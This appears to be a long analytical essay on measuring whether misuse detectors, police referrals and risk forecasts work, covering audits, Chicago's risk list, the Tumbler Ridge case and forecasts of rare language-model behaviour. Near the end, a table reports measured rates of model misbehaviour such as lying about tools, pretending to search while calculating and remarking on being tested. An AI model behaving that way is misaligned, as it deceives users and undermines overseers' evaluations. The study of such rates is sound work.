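The direct way to look for misses is to read a random sample of unflagged conversations. If the rate of dangerous conversations among all unflagged ones is p, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three, which says that if the sample contains no dangerous conversations, we can be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 3/n.

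| Rate to rule out | Random samples needed, with no cases found | Reading time at two minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 hours |

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* used a random sample of 5,000 conversations to measure refusals. If reviewers read a sample of that size and found no dangerous conversations, they could rule out only a rate of dangerous conversations above about 1 in 1,700.

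Even a very large audit may leave recall very uncertain. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, its classifier has caught 50 would-be attackers, and an audit of 300,000 unflagged accounts finds no others. The accounts nobody read could still include up to 100 more, so recall could be anywhere from 33% to 100%.

The rule also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. If they wrongly mark 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations as dangerous, they will report about 300 cases in a sample of 300,000 even if none are dangerous. A language model could read the conversations much more cheaply, but it may miss the same cases as the classifier. If people check only the conversations the model flags, verification bias returns at that stage.

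A company that samples risky-looking accounts more heavily can correct for this by weighting each result by the inverse of the account's chance of selection. If reviewers read 1 in 10 of the riskiest unflagged accounts and 1 in 1,000 of the others, each violator they find in the first group adds 10 to the estimate, and even one unexpected violator in the second adds 1,000. Leipus (2026) simulated such schemes in *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms* and found that targeted sampling can make estimates much more stable, but can also bias them if the classifier's error rates or thresholds don't suit the true prevalence.

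Random audits also intrude on privacy more than reviews of flagged accounts do, because nothing connects most of these people to any wrongdoing.

### What shadow mode can recover

A detector in shadow mode doesn't alter the outcomes it predicts. Shadow mode also helps developers catch errors. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes software that monitors an AI agent for plausible-looking fabrications. On its first run in shadow mode, the software wrongly flagged a star-rating field that about ten legitimate sources repeated, and the error would have recurred every day. The developers fixed it that day, and the software raised no flags during the next 26 days, a period they had registered in advance.

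If the days are independent, the rule of three puts the daily chance of a flag at no more than about 11% after 26 days without one. Those days don't show whether the software would catch a real fabrication. The evidence that it would came from an offline test in which it caught all six planted cases.

Cunningham and colleagues likewise measured a flag rate during their month of shadow mode, not the share of real misuse that their system flagged. To measure foresight, a company would have to follow the flagged users for months and find out what they did.

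Shadow mode also leaves some outcomes unobserved if the company still bans accounts that an older detector flags. Suppose the old and new detectors both flag 600 accounts, and only the new one flags another 400. The company can observe what the 400 users do, but it can't observe what the 600 banned users would have done, and they may well be the most dangerous.

### Comparing users who were treated differently

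A company can estimate the missing outcomes by comparing similar users whom it treated differently. Suppose it bans accounts with a risk score of 0.90 or more. Users at 0.89 and 0.91 are probably much alike, so the later behaviour of those at 0.89 is a reasonable guide to what those at 0.91 would have done without the ban.

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used this method on a data set of 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook's classifier for violence and incitement hid comments that scored above one threshold and deleted those above a higher one. Near the higher threshold, users whose comments Facebook deleted broke fewer rules afterwards. They also posted less for a while, but the drop in rule-breaking lasted longer. Hiding comments had small effects that weren't statistically significant.

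The researchers measured rule-breaking by counting later comments that Facebook hid or deleted, so a user who had learned to phrase threats in ways the classifier missed would have looked reformed. The comparison also works only if users can't deliberately keep their scores just below the threshold and no other policy starts at the same score. Its results apply only near the threshold and are weak evidence about users with much higher scores. Users are also easier to follow after a comment is hidden or deleted than after a ban, because banned users are no longer on the platform.

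Randomisation gives a clearer answer and can cover a wider range of scores. Suppose a company has 20,000 accounts flagged for possible fraud. It randomly chooses half to receive a warning and an identity check, and only observes the others. If 300 users in the observed half and 200 in the warned half commit fraud, the flags' precision without intervention was 3%, and the warning and check prevented about a third of the fraud. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance.

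Such a trial tests the response along with the classifier. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that institutions should judge predictive systems by how they change decisions and outcomes. They cite a trial in which randomly chosen caseworkers received software for recommending employment programmes but largely ignored it. A misuse classifier could fail the same way if overworked reviewers dismissed its warnings. Balcarcel and colleagues add that randomised trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Trials of fraud warnings should be faster because fraud is common, but no company has enough violent attackers for such a trial.

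### Substitutes for rare or hidden events

When attacks are too rare to test a detector against, a company could use less severe acts, such as sending a threat to a real person or trying to buy an illegal weapon. Akpinar and colleagues similarly couldn't observe psychological harm in chat records, so they measured eight chatbot behaviours that might contribute to it. They don't treat any single instance of these behaviours as evidence that a user was harmed.

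A substitute is useful only if it is closely related to the event that matters. Small earthquakes are a good guide to where larger ones will happen, which seismologists could check because they had records of both. A company with only five known attackers can't check whether the people who send threats are the ones who attack. Its detector might be very good at finding angry users who write threats but miss the users who quietly plan attacks.

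Experts can also estimate the missing outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for patients whose treatment made it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. It uses ordinary accuracy measures for patients with known outcomes and expert opinion for the others. After an arrest, investigators could judge how far a plan had gone, for example whether the suspect had bought a weapon or visited the target. Those judgments would be better evidence than the chat alone, but investigators who know about the arrest may overestimate the danger. A company should therefore report these cases separately from attacks that happened.

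### When is it acceptable to withhold action?

Shadow mode and randomised trials take no action against some flagged users. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that exempting people from moderation leaves harmful content in place, and that malicious users could exploit an experiment. In medicine, *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* similarly notes that giving every patient the same definitive test may not be clinically or ethically appropriate.

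This objection is decisive when a threat to someone's life is specific and credible. A better estimate of recall can't justify ignoring a murder plan that a reviewer has read. So before any audit or shadow test, a company should decide which findings require immediate action. It should report those cases as "acted on, outcome unknown" and not count them as hits or false alarms.

The objection is much weaker when nobody knows whether the response does any good. A ban may push an angry user towards a chatbot with no monitoring, and a police visit can endanger an innocent household. If there is no evidence that a warning works better than observation, choosing between them at random doesn't deprive anyone of a known benefit.

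Limited staff time strengthens the case for randomising. If reviewers can read only 1,000 of 5,000 flags with nearly the same score, 4,000 will go unread however the company chooses. Picking the 1,000 by lottery has little downside and gives a fair comparison between reviewed and unreviewed accounts. The company should still give priority to any flag with clear signs of urgency.

The people most at risk in such a trial are potential victims, who haven't agreed to take part and may not use the product. A company therefore shouldn't approve the trial on its own. An outside ethics board could limit how much extra harm the unreviewed group may cause, and stop the trial if early results reach that limit.

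## Reports to the police and watch lists of people

AI companies have only recently begun to report users to the police, but police departments, psychiatrists and schools have long tried to identify dangerous people. Some recorded what happened to the people they flagged, so researchers can count how often the warnings were right.

### Chicago's list

In March 2013, the Chicago Police Department sent its district commanders the names of 426 people it considered at high risk of involvement in gun violence. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated this pilot for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation.

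The names came from a model that scored each person using two counts of homicide victims. The first was victims who had previously been arrested with the person, and the second was victims who had been arrested with one of the person's fellow arrestees but not with the person. Police staff then changed some of the names, so the list wasn't limited to the highest scores. The model estimated who was likely to be killed, but the department treated everyone on the list as a "person of interest" and gave commanders no formal way to tell likely victims from likely attackers.

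Over the next year, three of the 426 people on the list were killed in homicides, a precision of 0.7%. Chicago had 405 homicides in that time, so recall was also about 0.7%. Saunders and colleagues report that people on the list were 233 times as likely to be killed as the average resident, but they used the homicide rate for residents without a criminal record.

| Reference group | Killed within a year | Expected deaths among 426 people | Gain |
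| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residents without a criminal record | 0.003% | 0.01 | about 230 |
| Everyone with an arrest record | 0.037% | 0.16 | 19 |
| Arrestees with at least one link to a victim | 0.36% | 1.5 | 2 |

(The paper's discussion gives 0.036% for the last group, but 64 deaths among 17,754 people is 0.36%.)

At the last reference rate, chance alone would produce three or more deaths about 20% of the time. Most of the model's predictive power came from the link itself. Arrestees with any link to a victim were about 12 times as likely to be killed as those without one, and choosing 426 people from the linked group at most doubled that group's rate. A list of everyone with a link would have included more than 60 of the year's victims, at a precision of about 0.4%.

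The list did better on shootings in general. Within a year, 29 of the 426 people on it (6.8%) had been victims of a shooting or arrested for one, compared with about 3% of other arrestees with links. A difference that large is unlikely to be luck, but the way police used the list may explain part of it. Nine people on the list were arrested for a shooting, compared with five in a group matched on risk score, age and criminal history. Officers told the researchers that they looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. An arrest that began this way would count as a successful prediction even though the list had helped cause it.

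The pilot also can't show whether a good list would prevent violence, because the department hardly used its list for prevention. Commanders got almost no guidance on what to do with the names. The researchers observed 48 presentations at the department's management meetings, and more than two-thirds didn't mention the list. Homicides fell by about four a month when the list came out, but the researchers found similar falls when they reran the analysis with fictitious starting dates as early as October 2012, five months before the list existed.

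The model's developers later reported that 29% of the 400 people ranked highest by a newer version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That would be far better than 6.8% in 12 months, even allowing for the longer period. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that neither the police nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 to 5. When RAND published its results for version 1, the department announced that it was already using version 5.

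By then the programme had grown well beyond 426 names. The department scored everyone arrested in the previous four years, and 399,412 people had a score by July 2018. The scores could cover a person arrested for a minor traffic offence but not a gunshot victim with no arrests. They didn't change between August 2016 and January 2019, whatever people did. The department shut the programme down in November 2019.

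### Risk checklists and school software

Psychiatrists and courts use structured checklists to judge whether a patient or prisoner is likely to become violent. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour in 73 samples involving 24 827 people* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) pooled studies that followed people for about four years on average. In the median sample, 41% of people whom a violence checklist rated as risky later committed a violent offence, compared with 9% of those rated low-risk.

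The base rate was much higher than in Chicago, which helps explain why precision was 41% rather than 0.7%. Nearly a quarter of all the participants offended again in some way. The violence checklists flagged about 92% of the people who became violent, but also about 64% of those who didn't, so a flag multiplied the odds of violence by only about 1.4 (0.92/0.64). In a population where 1 person in 100,000 will attack somebody, a person flagged by such a checklist would have a risk of about 1.4 in 100,000.

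A low rating was more informative, because it cut the odds of violence by a factor of four or five. Checklists like these might therefore be more useful for clearing people flagged by software than for finding dangerous ones. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the evidence didn't support using the checklists alone to decide on detention, sentencing or release.

Schools have weaker records of outcomes. In 2025 the Associated Press obtained data from the school district of Lawrence, Kansas, on Gaggle, a product that scans what students write on school accounts. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 of these false alarms came from homework.

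That gives a precision of a little over a third, which is high for this kind of software. But the officials judged whether an alert deserved attention soon after reading it, so the figure measures detection, as most evaluations of AI misuse classifiers do. We can't tell from it how many of the remaining 400 or so students would have come to harm or hurt someone, or how many students in trouble wrote nothing that the software recognised.

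### Tumbler Ridge

The best-documented case involving an AI company is the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister describing the company's part in the case. OpenAI made several decisions about the shooter, with different results.

| Stage | What happened | In hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated detection, by June 2025 | Software flagged the account | Hit |
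| Review for rule-breaking | OpenAI found a violation and banned the account | Correct |
| Review for referral | Staff saw no "credible and imminent planning" and didn't tell the police | Miss |
| Detection of returning users | OpenAI found a second account only after the shooter's name became public | Miss |

The Tumbler Ridge case therefore counts in favour of OpenAI's classifier and against its referral decision. The ban also didn't prevent the attack, which is rare direct evidence about what bans achieve, though it concerns only one person.

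Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice*, reports that a Mother Jones investigation found that the shooter had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months. The reviewers in June 2025 were looking at one account among many, without the hindsight that makes these conversations look like an obvious warning. How alarming the account should have seemed to them depends on how many other users wrote similar things and never hurt anyone.

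OpenAI has since changed its criteria. According to O'Leary, the company consulted mental health, behavioural and police experts several months before the letter, and it no longer expects a user to have discussed a target, a means and a time. She writes that OpenAI would refer the account under the new criteria if it were discovered today.

That may well be true, but it is a test on one past case whose outcome was already known. Kagan objected to the VAN group's revised earthquake rules for the same reason. OpenAI has a somewhat better defence than VAN did, because it apparently changed its criteria before the shooting and so can't have fitted them to it. But the people who applied the new criteria to the old account knew what the user had gone on to do. A rule that referred every flagged account to the police would also pass this test.

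### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) analyses what goes wrong when people judge forecasts only on the disasters that happened. Forecasters can then look good by always predicting disaster, since nobody will check the days without one. Those who give honest probabilities will seem to have failed, because even a well-founded warning of a rare event usually gives it a low probability.

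The logarithmic score makes the problem easy to see. Suppose the true probability of an attack is p\* and the forecast is p. If a tester scores every case, the expected score is

p\* log p + (1 − p\*) log(1 − p)

and it is highest when p equals p\*, so honesty pays. If the tester looks only at cases in which an attack happened, the second term disappears and the score is simply log p. It is then highest at p = 1, whatever the true probability is. Choosing the cases by their outcome has turned a proper score into one that rewards constant alarm.

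The same thing happens with yes-or-no referrals. Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts for violent content and the owners of two of them later attack someone.

| Rule | Referrals | Attackers referred | Attackers expected from a random choice | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict criteria | 20 | 1 | 0.04 | 25 |
| Looser criteria | 500 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Refer everyone | 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

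The looser criteria would have caught the second attacker, but only by making 480 more referrals. A random choice of 480 from the remaining 980 accounts would have included that person 49% of the time, so the extra hit is no evidence that the looser criteria separate attackers from other angry users. An inquiry after the second attack would still find that the strict criteria had failed and the looser ones would have worked.

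Lerch and colleagues don't conclude that testers should ignore the severity of events. They recommend scores that give extra weight to extreme outcomes but still count the cases in which nothing happened. For a forecast of the number of victims, one such score is

∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability of at most z victims, y is the actual number, and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The tester chooses the weight w(z) beforehand. For example, setting it to zero below four victims would make the score depend only on the forecast of mass killings. Even with this weight, someone who predicts a massacre every day gets a poor score whenever nobody dies, because F(z) is then far too low.

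For Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI therefore has to look at the accounts that did not lead to violence. It could take every account that it banned for violence in the first half of 2025 without telling the police, and ask reviewers to apply the new criteria to what was visible at the time. It should leave out the shooter's account, which the reviewers would probably recognise. The number of accounts they refer would show how many extra referrals the new criteria would have produced, and OpenAI could work it out from its own records within weeks.

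If the looser criteria had produced about 50 extra referrals, including one attacker, most people would consider the change well worth it. The case would be much weaker with 5,000. A single attack also leaves the long-run rate very uncertain. One attacker in 500 extra referrals is statistically compatible with a rate anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000. The true rate is probably lower than this record implies, because nobody would have studied these accounts if the shooting hadn't happened.

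The company would then need to learn what the others did. It would need help from the police in several countries, and it may not know who some of the users were. Even a partial answer would help. If the police traced 400 of 500 such users and found that none had been violent in the following year, the rate of violence among people like them would probably be below 1 in 130.

### Two hundred referrals

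OpenAI disclosed its figure of over 200 police referrals for July to September 2026 in a post of 30 October, *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. OpenAI also said in the post that the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo reports that OpenAI supported this claim with links to two news stories.

In the first case, police in Brazil allege that a farmer spent two months telling ChatGPT how he might murder his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that investigators received only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's answers.

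If those dates are right, the police arrested him around 20 June. The referral must have come before that, so it can't be one of the 200 or more that OpenAI made in the third quarter. It may have saved a child's life, but it is evidence about OpenAI's referrals in general and doesn't show how many of that quarter's were correct.

The second story is about cyberstalking in Florida. Cyberstalking can be frightening and dangerous, but it is a different target event from a violent attack. A company that counts an arrest for either as a success has broadened its target, which raises the chance of a hit.

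Anthropic also reports users to the police. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Software flagged the conversation, an employee judged the threat credible, and Anthropic informed the police, who arrested her. According to the sheriff, she said she had used Claude like a diary. Prosecution for this kind of offence is especially weak evidence of foresight, because the charge was making a written threat of violence and the alleged threat was the conversation itself. A conviction would show that she wrote the words and that they met the legal definition of a threat, but not whether she would ever have gone to the sheriff's office.

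All three cases are hits that somebody selected, and they would exist whether 5% or 95% of referrals were justified. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the October post gives no breakdown by outcome or place and no figure for an earlier quarter. Recall is just as uncertain. O'Leary puts the number of users in the hundreds of millions. Suppose there are 500 million and 1 in 100,000 seriously attacks someone in a given quarter. That makes 5,000 attackers, so even if all of 200 referrals were right, recall would be 4%. Most attackers probably never mention their plans to a chatbot, so it would be fairer to count only attacks that the user had discussed with ChatGPT, but nobody has published an estimate of how many there are.

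OpenAI already publishes more informative figures about government requests than about the referrals it starts itself, for which it gives only one total. Its report on government requests for July to December 2025 lists 224 requests for account data other than the content of conversations. The company disclosed data in response to 146 of them, covering 307 accounts.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page also lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, hundreds of times the rate of police referrals for violence. These reports are often easier to confirm than reports about future attacks, because an investigator can look at an image and decide whether it is illegal without waiting for later events.

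### The Community Safety Report

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, it will describe how the company detects and responds to violence, and include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data", but OpenAI hasn't said which data.

Anonymised examples could help other companies recognise warning signs. As evidence of foresight, they would have the same weakness as the two news stories, because OpenAI will choose them. These figures would be more useful:

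| Figure | What readers could learn from it |
| --- | --- |
| Accounts flagged for possible violence, reviewed, banned and referred | How selective each stage is |
| Referrals by country and type of threat | Which target events the company is trying to predict |
| Police findings 90 days after each referral, including "no threat found" and "no reply" | A rough estimate of precision |
| Violent acts by people whom OpenAI had banned but not referred | Misses at the referral stage |
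| Attackers later linked to an account that OpenAI never flagged | Misses at the first stage |
| The same figures for earlier periods | Whether a rise reflects new criteria or more threats |

The police findings would need careful definitions. Arrest is a poor measure because police may arrest someone because of the referral alone, much as Chicago's officers looked for suspects on their own list. A better measure would be evidence that the police found independently, such as both a weapon and a written plan. Even then, a search that finds nothing can't prove that the user was harmless.

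The first report can only describe the past, since most of its period is already over. The second could contain a prospective test if OpenAI published its target event, its time limit and its simple reference rule before January 2027. That rule could be to refer the same number of people at random from all the accounts banned for violence, or to refer the users with the most earlier violations. At about 200 referrals a quarter, six months would give roughly 400, enough to estimate precision to within about five percentage points if the police reported back on all of them.

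New safeguards will make referral figures harder to interpret. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically when a user seems to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. This may calm some users, but it will also cut off conversations in which others would have revealed a target or a date. A fall in referrals could therefore mean that fewer people are planning attacks, or that reviewers see less of what they are planning. OpenAI could distinguish these explanations more easily if it first introduced the feature for a random subset of users, with an exception for urgent threats.

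### How readily to call the police

The argument for referring more people rests on the harm that a single missed case can do. A company that reads a plausible plan to attack a school may be the only organisation that knows about it. The police can check whether the user owns a gun or has threatened anyone before, which the company usually can't, so a report that is weak by itself may be decisive when combined with what the police already know. In some places, the law has long placed a similar duty on therapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

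A therapist, however, knows the patient and has perhaps a few dozen others. An AI company monitors hundreds of millions of people it has never met, many of whom are writing fiction, joking or venting. If it applied a therapist's level of suspicion to all of them, it could easily send the police more false alarms than they could investigate, and some would take police time away from better leads.

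Wrongful contact with the police can also do serious harm. The Associated Press reported that a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was arrested after school software flagged an offensive joke she had made to classmates. According to a lawsuit, officers strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. An adult in distress might react badly to armed officers at the door. People who use a chatbot as a diary may also stop confiding in it once they learn that employees can read what they write. Some would lose a source of comfort, and the company would no longer see the warning signs it was looking for.

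Chicago's experience suggests that a list can do unintended damage when people other than its makers start using it. Every officer in the department could look up the scores, which also appeared in arrest reports from 2015. KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reports that the police used the scores to choose people for targeted raids. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General, one district commander thought that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department had identified only 16.3% as confirmed gang members. The Inspector General also warned that people who received an official visit because of their score might face harsher charges if later arrested, even if the arrests behind the score had never led to a conviction.

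The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, objected that the databases contained a disproportionate number of people of colour. The Inspector General found that the racial make-up of people with scores matched that of people arrested in Chicago. Both can be true because a model built on arrest records will repeat any imbalance in arrests. A chatbot company could create a similar imbalance if its classifiers misread slang or dialect.

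A numerical example helps show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a company makes 200 referrals, 1 in 20 concerns a person who would otherwise attack someone, and police visits prevent half of those attacks. The referrals prevent five attacks and lead to 190 unnecessary visits. Now suppose the company loosens its criteria and makes 2,000 more referrals, of which only 1 in 1,000 concerns a future attacker. These prevent one more attack and lead to 1,998 unnecessary visits. Someone could reasonably support the first set of referrals and oppose the second. The average for all 2,200 referrals, about 1 in 180, would hide this difference.

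The choice also depends on what the follow-up involves. Two thousand phone calls from a trained counsellor might be justified to prevent one attack, but two thousand armed searches would not be. A company that refers someone could state how confident it is and what it doesn't know, and include both sides of the conversation. It has little control over what happens next, especially abroad, where a report may pass through several agencies before it reaches a local officer.

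That loss of control is a reason to have stricter criteria for countries whose police are violent or corrupt, and to ask the police to report back. When OpenAI's information about the Brazilian farmer went to the FBI and then to Brasília, the outcome became public because journalists wrote about it. When an officer decides that there was never any danger, there will usually be no news story, and the company will learn of its mistake only if the police tell it.

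## Warnings about new and emerging risks

Companies, governments and researchers also warn about kinds of harm rather than particular people. A warning that "AI-enabled fraud is an emerging risk" could mean that a familiar kind of fraud will become more common, or that criminals will invent a new one. The second claim needs a different test because, unlike the first, it has no past rate to compare with.

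A testable forecast about a known harm gives a number, a period and a way of counting. For example, a company might predict that in the second quarter of 2027 its reviewers, using their current definition, will confirm at least 40 investment frauds per million accounts, up from 25 in the first quarter. A testable forecast about a new harm has to describe the event precisely enough for a stranger to recognise it. One example is a 10% chance that, by the end of 2027, a national cybersecurity agency confirms that a malicious prompt has copied itself between AI agents at three or more organisations. Someone other than the forecaster should check that no such case is already on record.

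### Persistence and trend

For a known harm, the simplest reference forecast is persistence, which predicts that the next period will equal this one. Trend continuation predicts that the latest change will repeat. If yₜ is the number of cases in period t, the two forecasts for the next period are

persistence: yₜ

trend: yₜ + (yₜ − yₜ₋₁)

Suppose a company confirms 400 cases in one quarter and 500 in the next. A persistence rule, which repeats the latest figure, predicts 500 for the following quarter, and a trend rule, which repeats the latest increase, predicts 600. If 590 cases follow, someone who warned of a sharp rise was right, but the trend rule also predicted it. If the 500 was unusually high and cases fall back to 420, persistence misses by 80 and the trend by 180. People tend to issue warnings after an alarming quarter, when a fall back to normal is quite likely, so persistence can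 be the harder rule to beat. A tester can run both rules on earlier years and adopt the better one before the test starts.

Google Flu Trends did worse than such a rule. It used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing doctors about flu-like illness. It was meant to be faster than the official figure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which typically comes out two weeks late. Its engineers went through 50 million search terms to find those that best matched 1,152 CDC data points. With so many terms, some will match by chance, and the engineers had to remove searches about high-school basketball, which has the same season as flu. The first version then missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season.

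An updated version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in late August 2011. A simple model that used only old CDC reports and the time of year had a much smaller average error. The last column uses that simple model as the reference in the skill formula.

| Method | Average error | Skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 | −0.56 |
| Old CDC reports and time of year | 0.311 | 0 |
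| Both combined, with a correction for Google's recent errors | 0.232 | +0.25 |

Even three-week-old CDC figures gave a better estimate than Google's. But the searches did contain useful information, since the combined model beat the simple one.

*Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, a follow-up on the 2013–14 season, attributes the errors partly to the engineers' decision not to use earlier CDC reports and partly to changes in Google's search engine. Google had started suggesting related searches and possible diagnoses, which could increase searches about flu without any increase in flu. AI companies have the same problem when they change a chatbot or a classifier, so the counting method has to stay fixed throughout the forecast period.

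### Forecasting wars

Researchers who forecast armed conflict have held open competitions that test their models against a rule that always predicts no change. The Peace Research Institute Oslo and Uppsala University run the Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS), which forecasts deaths in armed conflict. In its first competition, teams predicted how the monthly number of deaths in African countries and map cells would change between October 2020 and March 2021. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that the no-change rule beat most of the models on common measures.

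That result depends on the measure. Some country-level models beat the rule on squared error, but none did on a score that combined absolute error with a penalty for getting the direction wrong. Suppose a country has a 60% chance of no change and a 40% chance of 100 more deaths. A forecast of no change has an expected absolute error of 40, while a forecast of the average, 40 more deaths, has an expected absolute error of 48. The expected squared errors are 4,000 for no change and 2,400 for the average. Absolute error rewards forecasting the median outcome, which for most countries in most months is no change. The independent judges noticed that the absolute-error score favoured the rule and based their accuracy prize on squared error.

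On either measure, the models did badly where a warning would have been most useful. Most of them failed to predict the spread of fighting from Mozambique into Tanzania in October 2020. A few countries dominated the results, including Ethiopia, where the war in Tigray killed more than 1,300 people in one month.

The second competition therefore asked for a probability for every possible number of deaths. A single forecast of 1.2 deaths could mean a 60% chance of two deaths or a 1% chance of 120, and a government would respond to these very differently. Thirteen teams submitted forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025. In February 2025, with several months of that period still to come, PRIO reported that the organisers' benchmark was leading both the country and the map-cell rankings. The benchmark, called Conflictology, uses only the past record of conflict, much as a climatological forecast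 uses past weather.

One of the teams close behind it, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), found in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* that their models beat benchmarks of this kind on three measures with very few exceptions, although the score differences were tiny. Fewer than 0.4% of map cells have any deaths in an average month, so nearly all of every score comes from correctly predicting no deaths. Their simulations suggest that such small differences can reflect sizeable improvements.

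The researchers also ranked the models country by country. The benchmarks did better in countries without violence, and the new models did clearly better when they counted only countries and years with violence. The second result is weak evidence because of the forecaster's dilemma. The new models' advantage across all map cells is stronger evidence because it includes peaceful places. Mittermaier and colleagues add that current systems are much better at identifying places at risk than at predicting when fighting will start. Canada's defence department was running another competition in early 2026, according to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026).

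### Rare behaviour in large numbers of conversations

AI developers also forecast how often their own models will misbehave, and they can check these forecasts within weeks. Forecasting is difficult partly because a test of 1,000 requests may find no failures, yet the released model will answer billions.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from near misses. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still comply once in 10,000 attempts, and the researchers call this chance the request's elicitation probability. They estimate it for every request in a small test, take the ten highest values and fit a curve to them. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches, the curve is

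−log Q(n) = A × n⁻ᵏ

where A and k come from the fit. Suppose the worst request in 100 works once in a million attempts, and the worst in 1,000 works once in 10,000. The curve then predicts that the worst in 10,000 will work about once in 460 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60.

Jones and colleagues tested this with AI-written requests for help making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the observed value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the requests instead of using only the worst ones, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with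 34% for the new method.

These figures are for the chance that the model produces one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a key word, and the average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. The method was also right 75% of the time about whether the worst request would work in more than half of attempts. Without knowing how often the worst request did work that often, we can't tell whether always making the same prediction would have scored as well.

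Jones and colleagues didn't compare their forecasts with the previous model's rate, so the experiment can't show whether persistence would have done as well. They also drew the small test and the simulated release from the same pool of requests. The results therefore support extrapolation to more requests of the same kind, but not to users who change their methods.

*PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of generating realistic examples of a rare behaviour before release. Here too, none of the earlier training methods did better than a simple approach, which was to collect real examples by repeated sampling and train the model further on them.

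### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4

OpenAI has made the most direct comparison with persistence. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed its last reply, and had the unreleased model write a new one. Another model then graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies served as the forecast. After release, the researchers applied the same graders to about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 from March 2026.

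The table gives eight of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies. The previous rate is for GPT-5.2, which GPT-5.4 replaced.

| Misbehaviour | Forecast | Observed | Previous rate | Closer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 | Forecast |
| Help with violent crime | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 | Forecast |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 | Forecast |
| Remarks about being tested | 2.7 | 2.2 | 10.3 | Forecast |
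| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 88.7 | Forecast |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 | Previous rate |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 | Previous rate |
| "Calculator hacking" | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 | Previous rate |

(Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search.)

The simulation's forecast was closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories, and the previous rate was closer in nine. The researchers had registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat the previous rate on average, but the data didn't support it (P = 0.66). Based on the published rates, the typical error was a factor of about 1.75 for simulation and about 1.8 for the previous rate.

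Williams and colleagues point out that simulation was closer than "no change" in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. But "no change" was certain to be wrong by at least that much in those categories, and nobody knew before release which ones they would be. It is fairer to compare the two in the categories where simulation *predicted* a change that large. There were eight in the published figures, and simulation was closer in four.

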